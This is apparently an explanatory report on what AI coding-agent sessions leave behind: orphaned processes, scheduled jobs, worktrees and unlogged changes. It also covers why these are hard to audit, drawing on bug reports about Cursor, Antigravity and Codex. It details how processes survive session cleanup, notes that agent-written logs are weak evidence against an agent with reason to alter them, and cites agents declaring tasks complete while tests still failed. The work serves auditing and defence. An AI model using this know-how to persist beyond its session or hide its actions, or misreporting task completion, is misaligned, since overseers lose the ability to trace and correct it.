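# What AI agent sessions leave behind: lost files, processes and changes, and how they can be audited

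## Sessions, the things they leave behind, and what an audit needs

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read and edit files on a developer's computer, run commands, start other programs and call services over the network. A session is one continuous run of an agent, from an empty or restored context to its end. When a session ends, the model loses everything in its context. The files, running programs, scheduled jobs and changes in outside systems remain, and the next session usually begins without a record of them.

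An artifact is anything a session creates or changes that can outlast it. Users want most artifacts to remain, such as the changed files from a bug fix. The artifacts that cause problems are those that nobody asked for or nobody remembers, such as a test server that still occupies a network port, or a nightly job that a session set up in March for a project that ended in April. Finding these artifacts and working out what produced them is difficult, partly because the model itself retains so little.

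### Why the model keeps nothing

A language model on its own is a mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and returns a probability distribution over the next token. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which compares coding agents with operating systems mechanism by mechanism, notes that such a function has no side effects and no persistent state. Text from one call is available in the next only if something outside the model stores it and supplies it again.

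The commercial interfaces work the same way. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation with every request, and they may include earlier replies that Claude never produced. A trial feature lets the server hold the conversation, but it expires five minutes after the last request. OpenAI's interface can also refer back to a stored response. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that Codex does not use that option, mainly so that every request stays stateless and customers who want OpenAI to retain no data can still use the product.

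The conversation grows with each exchange, and the software sends all of it every time. It cannot grow forever, because every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, input and output together.

### What the harness adds

The software around the model is the harness. The word has older uses: programmers run code under a "test harness", and researchers grade models with an "evaluation harness". de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, separates these from the agent harness, which acts while the task is still under way, and sets four conditions for it:

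1. a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation;
2. tools through which the model can perceive and alter its surroundings;
3. management of what enters and leaves the context;
4. at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that does not depend on the model's obedience.

Bolin's account of Codex describes the loop. The harness sends the model the user's request, instructions and a list of tools. The model returns either a final message or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the result to the text and sends everything again. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool request, and a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. The user then reads a closing message, such as Bolin's example, "I added the architecture.md you asked for". Everything the tool calls did to the machine is also output, but nothing in the loop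 ensures that the closing message lists it all.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides what an agent reads and writes into four stores. The working context is the model's current input. The session history, or transcript, is the harness's stored record of messages, tool calls and results. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as files, processes or web pages. Persistent memory holds notes for later runs, often as plain memory files. Most of the problems arise because these stores have separate lifetimes. Deleting a step from the context does not undo the file write or network request it caused. Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its agent software states the converse: "Sessions persist the conversation, not the filesystem."

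### Where continuity breaks

The most obvious break is a new session. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, each session starts with a fresh context window and none of the earlier conversation. The two things that carry over are a file of standing instructions and up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of notes that the agent saved for itself. How useful such notes are in the next session depends on how the memory is designed. A user can instead resume an old session and restore its conversation, but someone has to know which session to reopen.

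Compaction breaks continuity within a session. When the context nears its limit, the harness replaces it with a shorter summary so that work can continue, and early details are the most likely to be lost. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test suite on which compaction methods kept, on average, only 17% of the constraints that users had set. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* notes that the original messages can be recovered only if the harness stored them elsewhere. Codex's current method also makes the record harder for a person to read, because part of what replaces the conversation is encrypted.

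A crash can destroy the record of a run as well as end the run. Anthropic first built its hosted agent service with the session log, the harness and the working environment in one container, so when a container failed, the session was lost. Any email the session had already sent would still have been sent. Anthropic's engineers then moved the log outside the container so that a new harness can read the events and continue from the last one.

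A subagent is an agent that another agent starts for part of a task, with its own context. Anthropic's documentation recommends subagents for work that would flood the main conversation, because the subagent "returns only the summary". This saves space, but the parent may have no record of a temporary directory or background program that the subagent created. Teams of agents lose more. *Agent Team Work Zone* (Wang, 2026) reports that when the session that owns a Claude Code team stops, the teammates' processes, their shared coordination state and anything they held only in context vanish. Resuming the session brings back only the lead agent, which may then try to message teammates that no longer exist. In releases before mid-2026, entries for dead teammates could also remain on disk as "ghosts".

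When a session moves to another machine, its conversation can arrive intact while its files are missing, or the reverse. Anthropic's software keeps transcripts only on the local disk unless a developer copies them to shared storage, and many cloud workers don't share a disk. Memory files and the contents of the working directory have to be transferred separately.

### The kinds of artifact

Local files are the largest group and the easiest to inspect. They include the code a user wanted, along with build outputs, caches, logs, downloads and abandoned drafts. Claude Code copies a file before its editing tools change it, so a user can rewind those edits.

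Processes are running programs, such as a development server or an emulator. Rewinding does not affect them, and they can keep running after the session that launched them ends because an operating system does not tie programs to conversations.

A scheduled job is an instruction to the machine to start a program later or at intervals. It has no process between runs, so a person who checks only the list of running programs then will miss it.

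A small change to settings, such as an altered configuration line or a newly installed package, can change how unrelated programs behave weeks later. Deleting a file that contains an access key leaves the key valid, because the service that accepts the key keeps its own record of it.

Changes in outside systems include sent emails, tickets, database rows, calendar entries and rented cloud machines. Claude Code's checkpoints cannot reverse these changes, which can also lead to others. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that after a run has ended, another actor can rely on the agent's output, or the output can set off an automated process. Correcting the agent's own memory then does not affect the people and programs that have already relied on the output.

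### Finding an artifact and knowing its cause

Later sessions and people often differ in which artifacts they can find, and finding an artifact is often not enough to establish its cause. A session can search thousands of files in a minute, but only where it has access, and only if its instructions give it a reason to look. A person may have wider access and can ask colleagues, but mostly sees what applications display.

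In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that finding what an earlier session left behind can fall well short of understanding it. They collected 198 states of code repositories and whole machines in which an earlier agent had declared its task complete although hidden tests still failed. Some of the machines had installed software and running emulators. They then gave five recent models the original request and the inherited state, with no transcript and no hint of failure. Compared with a clean start on the same tasks, success rates fell by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on the repository tasks and by 20.6 to 34.9 on the machine tasks.

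The agents inspected the earlier work and mostly kept it. In 58.9 to 88.2% of the failed repository runs, the same tests failed at the end as at the start, a pattern that Li and colleagues call acceptance bias. Li and colleagues selected states that looked finished but were wrong (the median repository state already passed 98.4% of its tests), so the figures are weak evidence of how often everyday leftovers mislead an agent. But they show that an agent with full access to an artifact can misjudge its status when nothing explains how it was made. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes the same gap in research files, where a stateless agent that reads the files learns what they contain but not why they are organised that way.

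An auditor needs provenance to establish a cause. Provenance is the recorded chain from an artifact back to the action, session and request that produced it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from traceability, which means only that someone can inspect the records. Provenance also includes the relations among those records, such as which tool result went into which file. Inspecting the artifact alone is rarely enough to identify the cause, because two quite different sessions can leave identical files.

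### What an audit needs, and four ways it fails

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability, the goal, means being able to decide whether a system complied with the rules and who was responsible. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to decide this. Auditing means reconstructing events from that evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly calls for authorised parties to be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's actions, during a run and afterwards.

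Nian and colleagues list five conditions for a defensible audit. The record must show what the agent did in enough detail to reconstruct it. It must cover the surrounding events, including retries, approvals and handovers. It must contain the facts needed to check a given rule, because a single missing field can make the rule impossible to check, however many events the log holds. It must identify the whole chain of responsibility. Finally, it must be protected against undetected changes.

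For a leftover artifact, an audit trail (the records from which someone else can establish what happened, when and by whom) can fail in four ways:

1. No record of the action ever existed. A session runs a script that rewrites forty configuration files and prints nothing. Claude Code's checkpoints do not track files that shell commands modify, and they usually miss a subagent's edits too, as Anthropic's page on checkpoints warns. The transcript holds the command, but no record lists the forty files.
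2. A record exists, but nothing links it to the artifact. Claude Code normally adds a line to a commit (a saved set of code changes) that credits Claude, and a user can switch that line off. The commit then looks like any other by the same developer. The transcript of the session that made it sits elsewhere on the disk, and the commit contains no pointer to it.
3. The record existed, and a person or a retention rule deleted it. Someone asks in June about a job that a session scheduled in April, but Claude Code clears transcripts after thirty days by default. Retention periods can be far shorter. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, found a fixed rule that deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours.
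4. The record exists and nobody has read it. Arthur, in *45 MB of Claude Code Sessions You Don't See*, relays one user's count from a single Windows machine, with 715 sessions on disk and 69 visible in the desktop application. This is a second-hand report about one computer, but the situation is an ordinary one.

The five conditions do not cover whether anyone reads the record. A system can be auditable without anyone auditing it, and better logging will not change that.

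### Undiscoverable to whom

An undiscoverable artifact is one that a given searcher, with the records and time available, would not find or could not tie to its cause. DataRobot's *Session persistence* documents a coding assistant that, on resuming, compares the files it was tracking with their saved fingerprints. It reports files that have changed or disappeared, but not new ones, because finding those would require a scan of the whole workspace. This check therefore misses a stray new file that anyone listing the directory would see. Discoverability also depends on when someone searches. If a transcript is deleted after 30 days, a question it could have answered on day 29 may have no answer on day 31.

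The forty rewritten files and the expired transcript come from ordinary work under default settings, without an agent or anyone else hiding anything. Deliberate concealment is rarer, although an investigator may find the same records missing in both cases. Shah and Kathrotia argue that diagnosing harmless faults and investigating attacks require the same records. When concealment is possible, however, the investigator also has reason to doubt the records themselves. The agents that *Ring-0 by Default* examines write their own logs. Such a log is good enough for tracing an honest mistake, but it is weak evidence against an agent that had a reason to alter it. A gap in the log does not show whether anything was concealed, especially where a retention rule would have produced the same gap on schedule.

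## How processes, files and scheduled jobs outlive the session that made them

A program runs until it finishes, crashes or receives a signal that ends it. A file stays until someone deletes it, and a scheduled job keeps starting programs until someone removes its entry. What a session leaves behind therefore depends on how it created each of these and on what the harness cleans up.

Linux also uses "session" to mean a set of processes that share a terminal. Calling this a "process session" avoids confusion with an agent's session, which is unrelated.

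### A command started in the background

A shell is a program that reads commands and starts other programs. Bash is the usual one on Linux. Suppose a developer types `python3 app.py &` into a terminal window to start a web server. The ampersand makes Bash start the command in the background and return to the prompt at once. Four things happen:

1. The kernel, the core of the operating system, creates a new process, gives it a process ID and records Bash as its parent.
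2. Bash puts the process in a process group of its own. As Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)* explains, each group belongs to a process session, and the whole process session shares one controlling terminal, which here is the window.
3. Bash adds the command to its table of jobs. It prints a line such as `[1] 25647`, which GNU's *Job Control Basics* decodes as job number 1 with process ID 25647.
4. The server's group stays in the background. Pressing Ctrl-C interrupts only the foreground group, so it does not stop the server.

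If the developer now closes the window, the terminal hangs up and the kernel sends a hang-up signal, SIGHUP, to the leader of the process session, according to Linux man-pages' *setsid(2)* (2026). The leader is normally Bash, which exits on SIGHUP. An interactive shell first resends the signal to all its jobs, according to GNU's *Signals*. SIGHUP ends any program that isn't set up to handle or ignore it, so the server stops.

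Typing `exit` has a different result. No terminal has hung up, so Bash doesn't send its jobs a hang-up signal unless the `huponexit` option is on. When Bash ends, the kernel signals only the foreground group, which doesn't include the server. The server keeps running, and the developer may never know, because Bash doesn't warn about running jobs unless another option, `checkjobs`, is on. The fish shell behaves differently. Its *disown* page notes that it sends its jobs a hang-up signal whenever it terminates.

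### What nohup, disown and setsid change

The command `nohup`, short for "no hang-up", starts a program that ignores SIGHUP. If the program's output would otherwise go to a terminal, `nohup` appends it to a file called `nohup.out` in the current directory, or in the home directory if the current one is not writable, according to GNU's *nohup* page. Because it appends, output from several sessions can end up in one file with nothing to mark where each run began.

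`nohup` creates `nohup.out` only when its output would otherwise go to a terminal. A harness usually collects output through a file or a pipe, so an investigator may find no `nohup.out` even if an agent has used `nohup` repeatedly.

`nohup` does less than people often think. The ampersand, not `nohup`, puts the program in the background. `nohup` also doesn't change the program's process session, and the program still receives SIGTERM, the termination signal that an ordinary `kill` sends. Some of the confusion may come from the 1970s version in Version 7 Unix, which *NOHUP(1)* says ignored SIGTERM as well as the hangup signal.

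When Bash ignores a signal, the commands it runs inherit that setting. A Bash script started with `nohup` therefore protects everything it launches from hangup signals, including programs that never appear next to `nohup` in a transcript.

`disown` changes the shell's records, not the program itself. According to Bash's help text, *disown*, the plain form removes a job from the job table, while the `-h` form keeps it there but stops Bash from passing on a hang-up signal. In the fish shell, `disown` makes the shell lose "all knowledge of the job". The plain form thus keeps the program running but removes it from one of the places where someone could have found it.

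`setsid` starts the program in a new process session with a new process group and, at first, no controlling terminal. Closing the old window then has no effect on the program, although a SIGHUP sent to it directly would still end it. A process that already leads a group cannot start a new session, so in that case `setsid` first creates a copy of itself, according to *setsid(1)*. A background job in an interactive shell leads its own group, so the ID that Bash prints belongs to the short-lived original, and the program runs under a different ID.

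| Typed in interactive Bash | What changes | Does the program survive closing the window? | Is it still in Bash's job list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `app &` | Bash does not wait for it | Usually not | Yes |
| `nohup app &` | The program ignores SIGHUP | Yes | Yes |
| `app &`, then `disown` | Bash forgets the job | Yes, unless it fails on writing to the closed terminal | No |
| `setsid app &` | New process session, no terminal | Yes | No, once the copy has taken over |

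### When the parent ends

Every process has a parent ID, which can help trace a leftover program back to an agent only while the parent is alive. When a process ends, its children pass to init, the first process on the system, or to the nearest "subreaper", according to Linux man-pages' *_exit(3)*. A subreaper is a process that has registered with the kernel to adopt any orphaned descendants. Systemd, the service manager on most Linux distributions, uses one, according to Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER(2const)* (2026). The orphaned process keeps running, but the process list now shows the adopter's ID in place of the original parent's.

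A search for processes whose parent is init misses orphans that a subreaper has adopted, and it also returns system services that init itself started. The process group and process session numbers are better clues. A child inherits both, and adoption does not change them, so leftover processes from one shell can still share a number after the shell exits.

### Why a plain background command can survive under a harness

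Agents rarely work in an interactive shell. Claude Code, for example, runs each shell command in a separate process, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*. A shell started only to run one command is non-interactive, and according to GNU's manual, only interactive shells resend SIGHUP. If an agent runs `python3 app.py &` this way, the shell starts the server and exits without sending it a signal. If the harness has no terminal, as on a build machine, no hang-up can occur either. The server therefore keeps running even without `nohup`.

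Bash leaves job control off by default in non-interactive shells, so background commands ignore keyboard interrupt and quit signals. A harness that imitates Ctrl-C by sending an interrupt signal to the whole process group would stop the foreground command but leave a server running in the background.

When a person runs the harness in a terminal window, whether a server it started survives can depend on whether the person quits the agent before closing the window. Suppose the harness runs its commands in its own process group, which is in the foreground. If the person closes the window while the agent is still running, the hang-up signal reaches that group and ends the server, unless `nohup` protected it. If the person quits the agent first, the server keeps running after the window closes. No signal reaches it, because the harness's job has already left Bash's table and its group is no longer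 in the foreground. If the harness instead gives each command a new process session, the server survives in both cases.

The same design leaves the job list empty. The Linux Documentation Project's *Job Control Commands* states that the current shell maintains job numbers, while the system maintains process numbers. The shell that started the server has exited by the time the agent runs its next command, so `jobs` prints nothing, even if the server started ten seconds ago.

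An agent can also leave a process running without explicitly starting one in the background. CLI Agent Spec's *Child Process Leakage*, an unsigned guide to designing command-line tools, describes a tool that starts a file watcher, exits with a success code and leaves the watcher running. In another example, a leftover process holds a lock and the tool's next run fails. These are illustrations, and the guide has no measurements. Searching a transcript for `nohup` or an ampersand would miss the watcher, because the command that launched it contained neither.

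### What Claude Code stops and what it keeps

Claude Code has a background feature of its own that gives each command a task ID and an output file. What happens to such a command depends on the kind of session:

- In an ordinary interactive session, Claude Code cleans up background tasks when it exits, according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*.
- In a non-interactive run, it ends background shell commands about five seconds after the final result. If the run receives SIGTERM, Anthropic documents that Claude Code ends the process tree of any shell command still running.
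- In a background session, which runs under a supervisor program without a terminal, shell commands that the main agent started carry over when the session's process stops or restarts. Deleting the session stops them, according to Anthropic's page on these sessions.
- Resuming a session does not restart the background commands that were running when it ended.

An agent can end up with a background process by accident. When a command passes its time limit, two minutes by default, Claude Code usually moves it to the background instead of stopping it. The move and the task ID appear in the command's result, so in this case the transcript records the process.

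These rules apply to commands that Claude Code tracks. The *Tools reference* passage on background commands mentions neither `nohup` nor `setsid`. Read literally, a rule about the process tree of a command "still running" would not cover a server started with `nohup python3 app.py &`, because the shell command has already finished and the server has a new parent. Claude Code may do more than its documentation describes, and testing the installed version would show whether it stops such a server.

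A harness's own records can also disappear while the effects remain. Builderforce's manual *Background Exec and Process Tool* describes a list of background commands that exists only in memory and is lost on restart. In Claude Code, a user can run a shell command as a background job with no model involved. The captured output is never written to disk, and both the output and the job's row disappear about five minutes after the command exits.

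Moving a live session to the background can also lose a record. If a foreground command takes too long to finish, Claude Code stops it, and the continued session has no record that it started. Anthropic warns that Claude may then run it again. If the command was halfway through changing a database, the second run starts on a partly changed database without the agent knowing.

### What still identifies a leftover process

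An orphaned process still has many identifying marks. On Linux most of them are readable under `/proc`, a directory with one entry per process:

- The command line gives the program and its arguments, although something like `node server.js` fits thousands of projects.
- The working directory often names the project.
- The start time narrows the search to sessions that were active at that moment.
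- Open ports and files show what the process is serving and where it writes its log.
- The environment, a set of named values that a process inherits from its parent, sometimes identifies the session.

Claude Code gives each background session an environment variable, `CLAUDE_JOB_DIR`, which holds the path of a directory named after the session's ID. A server started from such a session would normally inherit the variable, so anyone who reads the server's environment could learn which session launched it. Anthropic provides the variable for temporary files, and its usefulness for tracing processes is incidental.

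A process's control group can also help show where the process came from. A control group is a named set of processes whose memory or other resources the kernel counts and limits together. A new process starts in its parent's control group, and neither `setsid` nor adoption by init moves it out. On a systemd machine, the group's name usually identifies a login or a service, so an investigator can distinguish leftover processes from system services but can't tell apart two agent sessions in the same login. When the user sets a memory limit, Claude Code can put a session's shell commands in a memory control group, but this helps only if the investigator can match that group to the session.

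None of these marks contains the request or the reason for it. A process list can show that `python3 app.py` has been running in `~/shop` since 15:12 on Monday. It usually cannot show whether anyone still needs the process, or whether a person or an agent started it, because both use the same account. A saved process ID is also weak evidence. The system eventually reuses numbers, so a note reading "server is 25647" may later refer to an unrelated program. Restarting the machine ends the process and removes all these marks.

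### Scheduled jobs

Scheduled jobs survive restarts and are often harder to trace than processes. Cron, the traditional Unix scheduler, keeps a table of jobs for each user. For example, the line `0 2 * * * /home/ana/shop/refresh.sh` runs a script at 2 a.m. every day. The format has no field for who added the line, when or why, so the table includes those facts only if someone wrote them in a comment. Because cron starts the job, a process list taken while the script is running traces it to cron, not to the session that scheduled it.

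Systemd normally schedules a job with a timer file and a service file. `systemctl list-timers` lists the system's timers, but a user's own timers appear only with the `--user` option. On macOS, launchd reads job descriptions from several folders, including `LaunchAgents` in the user's library, whose jobs it loads at login. Both systemd and launchd can restart a program that stops, so someone who kills a leftover server may see it return seconds later under a new process ID unless they also remove the job's entry.

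Claude Code's `CronCreate` tool schedules prompts as tasks that belong to an agent session. Despite the tool's name, `crontab -l`, which prints a user's cron table, does not list these tasks. They run only while Claude Code is open and idle. Recurring tasks expire after seven days, which Anthropic describes as a bound on how long a forgotten loop can run. Resuming a session restores its unexpired tasks, so a task created on Monday can stop running when the session closes on Tuesday and start again when someone resumes it on Friday. None of these limits apply to a job that a session adds to the real cron table with a shell command.

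Claude Code can also schedule tasks that outlast the session. Desktop tasks survive restarts and need no open session, but they run only while the app is open and the computer is awake. Cloud tasks run on Anthropic's machines even when the user's computer is off, so searching that computer's processes won't find them. If a scheduled task starts a new agent session each time, every run can leave its own artifacts.

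### Files that git status does not list

Developers often check what an agent changed by running `git status`. Git is the version-control system that most software projects use, and this command compares the last commit, the changes staged for the next commit and the files in the working directory. By default it leaves out much of what agents produce:

- Ignored files. Projects tell git to ignore build output, installed packages, logs, caches and local settings, which is where many by-products of a session go. Adding `--ignored` lists them.
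- Stashes. `git stash` sets unfinished changes aside and restores the files to their last committed state. The status is then clean, while the changes wait in a separate list that `git stash list` prints.
- Extra worktrees. A worktree is a second working copy attached to the same repository. Running `git status` in one copy does not show which files have changed in another.
- Commits on other branches. Once a session has committed its changes, they are no longer uncommitted, so the status does not list them.
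- Git's own settings and hooks. A hook is a script that git runs at a moment such as a commit. Hooks normally sit in the `.git` directory, which the status does not cover.

Files outside the repository, such as configuration in the home directory and files in temporary directories, do not appear at all. Many Linux systems clear `/tmp` at restart or delete files there that nothing has used for some days. If a server rarely writes to its log, a cleaner may delete the log while the server still has it open. The server then keeps writing to the deleted file, which takes up disk space but appears in no directory, and the contents are lost when the server stops.

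Agents now routinely create extra worktrees. Claude Code usually moves a background session into its own worktree, under `.claude/worktrees/`, before it edits files. If the agent changes code there, it commits without asking and pushes the branch when the repository has a remote copy, unless its instructions leave git to the user. The main working copy can therefore look unchanged when the new code is already on a shared server.

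According to Anthropic, what remains after a session is deleted depends partly on how it is deleted. Deleting it from agent view, the terminal screen that lists background sessions, also removes the worktree and any uncommitted changes. The command `claude rm` keeps the worktree and the session's row if there are uncommitted changes. Both methods leave worktrees that the user created on disk, along with any directory that has lost the small file linking it to git.

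### Changes that file checkpoints miss

Claude Code's checkpoints record only the changes an agent makes with its editing tools. Claude Code creates a checkpoint at every prompt and keeps file snapshots for the latest 100. The rewind menu offers to restore code only when there is a tracked edit to reverse. If an agent rewrites forty files with a script and makes no other edits, the menu doesn't offer to restore code, and a user could wrongly conclude that nothing changed.

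Changes made by hand or by another session at the same time are normally missing too, unless they affect files the current session also edited. Restoring skips symbolic links and hard links, which are extra names for files stored elsewhere. Some developers use links to keep their personal settings in one place, and the package manager pnpm uses them for installed code. Claude Code warns that it skipped a number of files. It names them in a debug log, but only if the user turned on debug logging before restoring, according to Anthropic.

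Other products have similar gaps. CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)* also excludes files changed by shell commands. Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services, does not track files outside the working directory and deletes its checkpoint store when the session ends, so the next session cannot consult it. Checkpoints are useful for undoing a recent edit but unreliable as an inventory of what a session changed.

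### Monday's server and Tuesday's stale page

An invented but ordinary case shows how these gaps combine. On Monday afternoon a developer asks an agent to preview the price page of an online shop. The supplier's price service starts refusing requests because the tests call it too often, so the agent makes the shop reuse prices for a day. It runs three shell commands in the project directory:

```
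mkdir -p /tmp/preview
sed -i 's/cache_seconds = 0/cache_seconds = 86400/' ~/.config/shop/config.toml
nohup python3 app.py --port 8000 > /tmp/preview/server.log 2>&1 &
```

The `sed` command edits a settings file outside the repository. The last command starts the server and sends its log to a temporary directory, so `nohup` creates no `nohup.out`. The server keeps page templates in memory and saves prices in `.cache/`, which git ignores. The agent reports that the preview works, and the developer quits the agent and goes home. This example assumes that the harness ends only the tasks it tracks and that the computer sleeps overnight without restarting.

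On Tuesday morning the developer asks a new session to change the page's layout. The agent edits the template, but port 8000 still serves Monday's page. The new code is correct and the cause of the old output isn't in the repository, so the agent could spend a long time rewriting the template unnecessarily.

| Search on Tuesday | Monday's server | Log file | Changed setting | Saved prices | Request and reason |
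|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git status` | No | No | No | No, git ignores them | No |
| Process list | Yes, with its command and start time | No | No | No | No |
| Port list | Yes, as the process using port 8000 | No | No | No | No |
| Job list (`jobs`) | No, the new shell has an empty table | No | No | No | No |
| Transcript search | The launch command, but not whether the server still runs | Yes, its path | Yes, the `sed` command | Only if a command or its output mentioned them | Yes, while the transcript exists |

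The quickest way to trace the server is through the port list, which gives its process ID. The process list then shows that the server started on Monday at 15:12. The agent stops it and starts a new one. The new layout appears, but the prices are still Monday's, and no leftover process explains them.

If the agent searches Monday's transcripts around 15:12, it finds the launch command, the change to `cache_seconds` and the supplier's refusals that prompted the change. Checkpoints would not have helped, because the agent changed the setting through the shell. Without the transcript, an agent that did find the setting might put it back to zero, and the supplier would start refusing requests again.

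## What users and laboratory observers have found left behind

One user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, lost one to two hours because the agent had left copies of their website running that weren't visible in any window. The user posted a screenshot showing more than a dozen copies in *FastAPI run from agent mode left open*, a thread on Cursor's forum. Edits to the page's layout and styling appeared at once, but edits to the server's code had no effect, presumably because an old copy was still responding to requests. When the user asked a model to investigate, it started another copy.

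The person who opened the thread had closed Cursor on Windows 11 and found the server's port still in use. The process ID listed for the port was invalid, so it didn't identify the server. The parent process was a `python.exe` that ran from outside the project's directory. On Windows, a port can stay listed under the ID of a dead process if a child process inherited the port, which may be what happened here. The thread closed automatically 30 days after its last reply and contains no fix.

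### Tests that ran on after the editor closed

A more careful report, *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, comes from a user who ran a May 2026 version of Cursor on Windows with the project inside Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which runs Linux within Windows. The user reported four test processes that had been running for 19 to more than 25 hours, each using about one full processor core. Closing Cursor had not stopped them, and its terminal panel did not show them. Their parent was WSL's `init`, which had process ID 2662, so a search for orphans with parent ID 1 would have missed all four.

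The user tied the processes to the agent mainly through their command lines, which matched commands from an earlier agent session, including one that killed a process and then started the test again. The session, from about 21 May, was no longer accessible, so the user could not give Cursor the request ID that its bug form asks for.

Cursor's staff replied that this was a known bug. The wrapper program that confines the agent's commands can hang while starting, the agent then tries again, and nothing cleans up the earlier attempt. They suggested switching to an older terminal tool that doesn't use the wrapper and so lacks its protection. For the processes already running, they suggested `pkill -f 'bun test'` or killing them one at a time. `pkill` ends every process it can whose command line contains those words, including any test the user started by hand. The thread contains no permanent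 fix.

Staff had given a similar answer about a version from December 2025. In *Possible memory leak with test command?*, a macOS user found that processes of the test runner Vitest kept running after the agent's conversations ended. Staff called this a "known issue" in how the agent's background terminals shut down and said the team was working on a fix. Meanwhile, the user wrote a second test command that runs once without watching for file changes and told the agent to use it. After that, no more processes were left behind.

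That solution suggests that Cursor was only partly at fault. A test runner that watches for changes is meant to keep running until someone stops it, so an agent that starts one in every conversation needs a harness that reliably stops it. Staff traced the WSL problem, reported about five months later, to the wrapper, so it isn't evidence that the promised fix failed.

### Tool servers from finished conversations

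In these Cursor cases, the agent ran the command that left something behind, but many other reports concern programs that no agent chose to start. Agents often reach databases, browsers and documentation through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to a model. The harness often starts the program that provides these tools, called an MCP server, on the user's machine, and the model is given only the tools. If the harness does not stop the server afterwards, the agent has no particular reason to stop it.

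A user of Antigravity, Google's agent-based code editor, counted 1,706 leftover processes belonging to one database tool after about 11 days of normal use. The report, *[Bug] All MCP server processes are orphaned after conversation ends*, concerns a build from 2 April 2026. After the user killed all the leftover tool servers, the amount of swap in use (disk space used when memory runs short) fell from 38.8 to 11.0 gigabytes.

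The report's swap figures are more reliable than its memory estimates. At the stated 65 megabytes per process, 1,706 processes would need about 111 gigabytes, but the report gives a total of 14.4 gigabytes. The process count may also overstate the number of servers, because the user counted every process whose command line contained the tool's name. The report's process tree shows three of these for each server: a shell, a package launcher and the server itself. The true number may be nearer 570, which is still a lot for 11 days.

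Other users have found related problems in Antigravity. *[Bug] MCP Servers Spawn Per-Workspace* describes a separate set of tool servers for each open project, which together took up about 10 gigabytes on an idle Windows machine. The user who reported this also mentions a fix in version 1.19.6, but it was for unwanted terminal windows. *[Bug] [RAM+CPU single-core] Orphan after window close* describes part of the editor itself that kept running after the window closed.

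### Three Codex issues

OpenAI's Codex had the same kind of leak, and there someone traced it through the code. *The Subagent Resource Leak Problem*, a technical article from April 2026, summarises three reports from the public issue tracker:

| Issue | Version | What the user found | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12491 | Codex app 0.98.0 | 1,319 "zombie" Codex processes and 1,537 orphaned Node processes | About 37 GB, plus 40 GB of swap |
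| 17574 | Codex CLI 0.120.0 | 791 processes from two tool servers | About 13.5 GB |
| 17832 | Not given | 213 pairs of processes from a browser tool | 13.6 GB |

A zombie is a process that has ended but whose parent has not collected its exit status. It keeps an entry in the process table but uses almost no memory. If the user meant "zombie" in this sense, nearly all of the 37 gigabytes in issue 12491 must have belonged to the Node processes.

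According to the article, the leak worked as follows:

1. Codex starts a subagent and gives it a session of its own.
2. The new session starts a fresh copy of every local tool server in the user's configuration. Each copy is typically two processes, so five servers add ten processes per subagent.
3. The subagent finishes, and Codex runs its shutdown routine.
4. The routine ends the subagent's shell commands but not its tool servers, which keep running.

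The number of leftover processes thus grows with the number of subagents multiplied by the number of servers. By the article's calculation, 40 subagents with five servers each would leave 400 processes, which at typical process sizes would use about 14 gigabytes. This is an estimate, not a measurement, but it is of the same order of magnitude as the users' figures.

Version 0.120.0 included a partial fix that cleaned up tool servers when a client disconnected from Codex's background server, but it did not change what happened when a subagent finished. Issue 17832's reporter also called the problem a regression, because the browser tool was still leaking after an earlier repair, and proposed an 11-line change that would make the shutdown routine close the tool servers too. The issues were still open on 18 April 2026.

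First-hand posts on OpenAI's forum fit this account. In *STDIO MCP Servers (Docker cmd) per sub-agent never release*, a user whose tool servers ran in Docker containers saw tens of them, perhaps as many as a hundred, build up after outliving their subagents. The difference is that these servers went away when Codex exited, so someone who looked for leftovers only after closing it would have found none.

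The *codex desktop lifecycle note* from codex-agent-mem, one such tool server, compared two ways of running Codex with the same configuration. One-off runs from the command line ended cleanly, and the servers accumulated only under the desktop app, which stays open for long periods. The note's author had an interest in clearing their own tool of blame, and accepts that it could make the problem worse. The comparison is still useful because the tool servers were the same in both cases.

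Cleaning up by hand also has risks. In *Codex Subagents spawn tons of MCP instances*, a user describes killing servers that looked orphaned and getting an error from a Codex session that was still running, presumably because it was using one of them. The user then suggested telling agents to remove orphaned servers after each run. Agents would also have trouble identifying which servers are orphaned, since a server in use and an abandoned one can have identical command lines.

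Leftovers can accumulate even without a task. *Codex desktop app on macOS continuously creates zombie SkyComputerUseService processes* describes zombies that piled up while the app was idle, until the user changed a setting that hides a picture-in-picture window. Zombies use little memory, but the process table has a limit. *Bug Report*, which concerns Codex processes under the ChatGPT app for macOS, recommends `kill` for when the machine can no longer start new processes, because the command is built into the shell and doesn't need one.

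### Finished commands still listed as running

The opposite error also occurs, where the harness tells the agent that a finished command is still running. In *Bug*, an Antigravity user on Linux describes this happening even when the command's output and a fresh prompt were visible in the terminal. The agent kept checking the status for five to ten minutes or more, until the user cancelled it and pasted in the output by hand. Antigravity listed some commands as having been running for over six hours. The fault was intermittent, but once it affected a command, the status never corrected itself.

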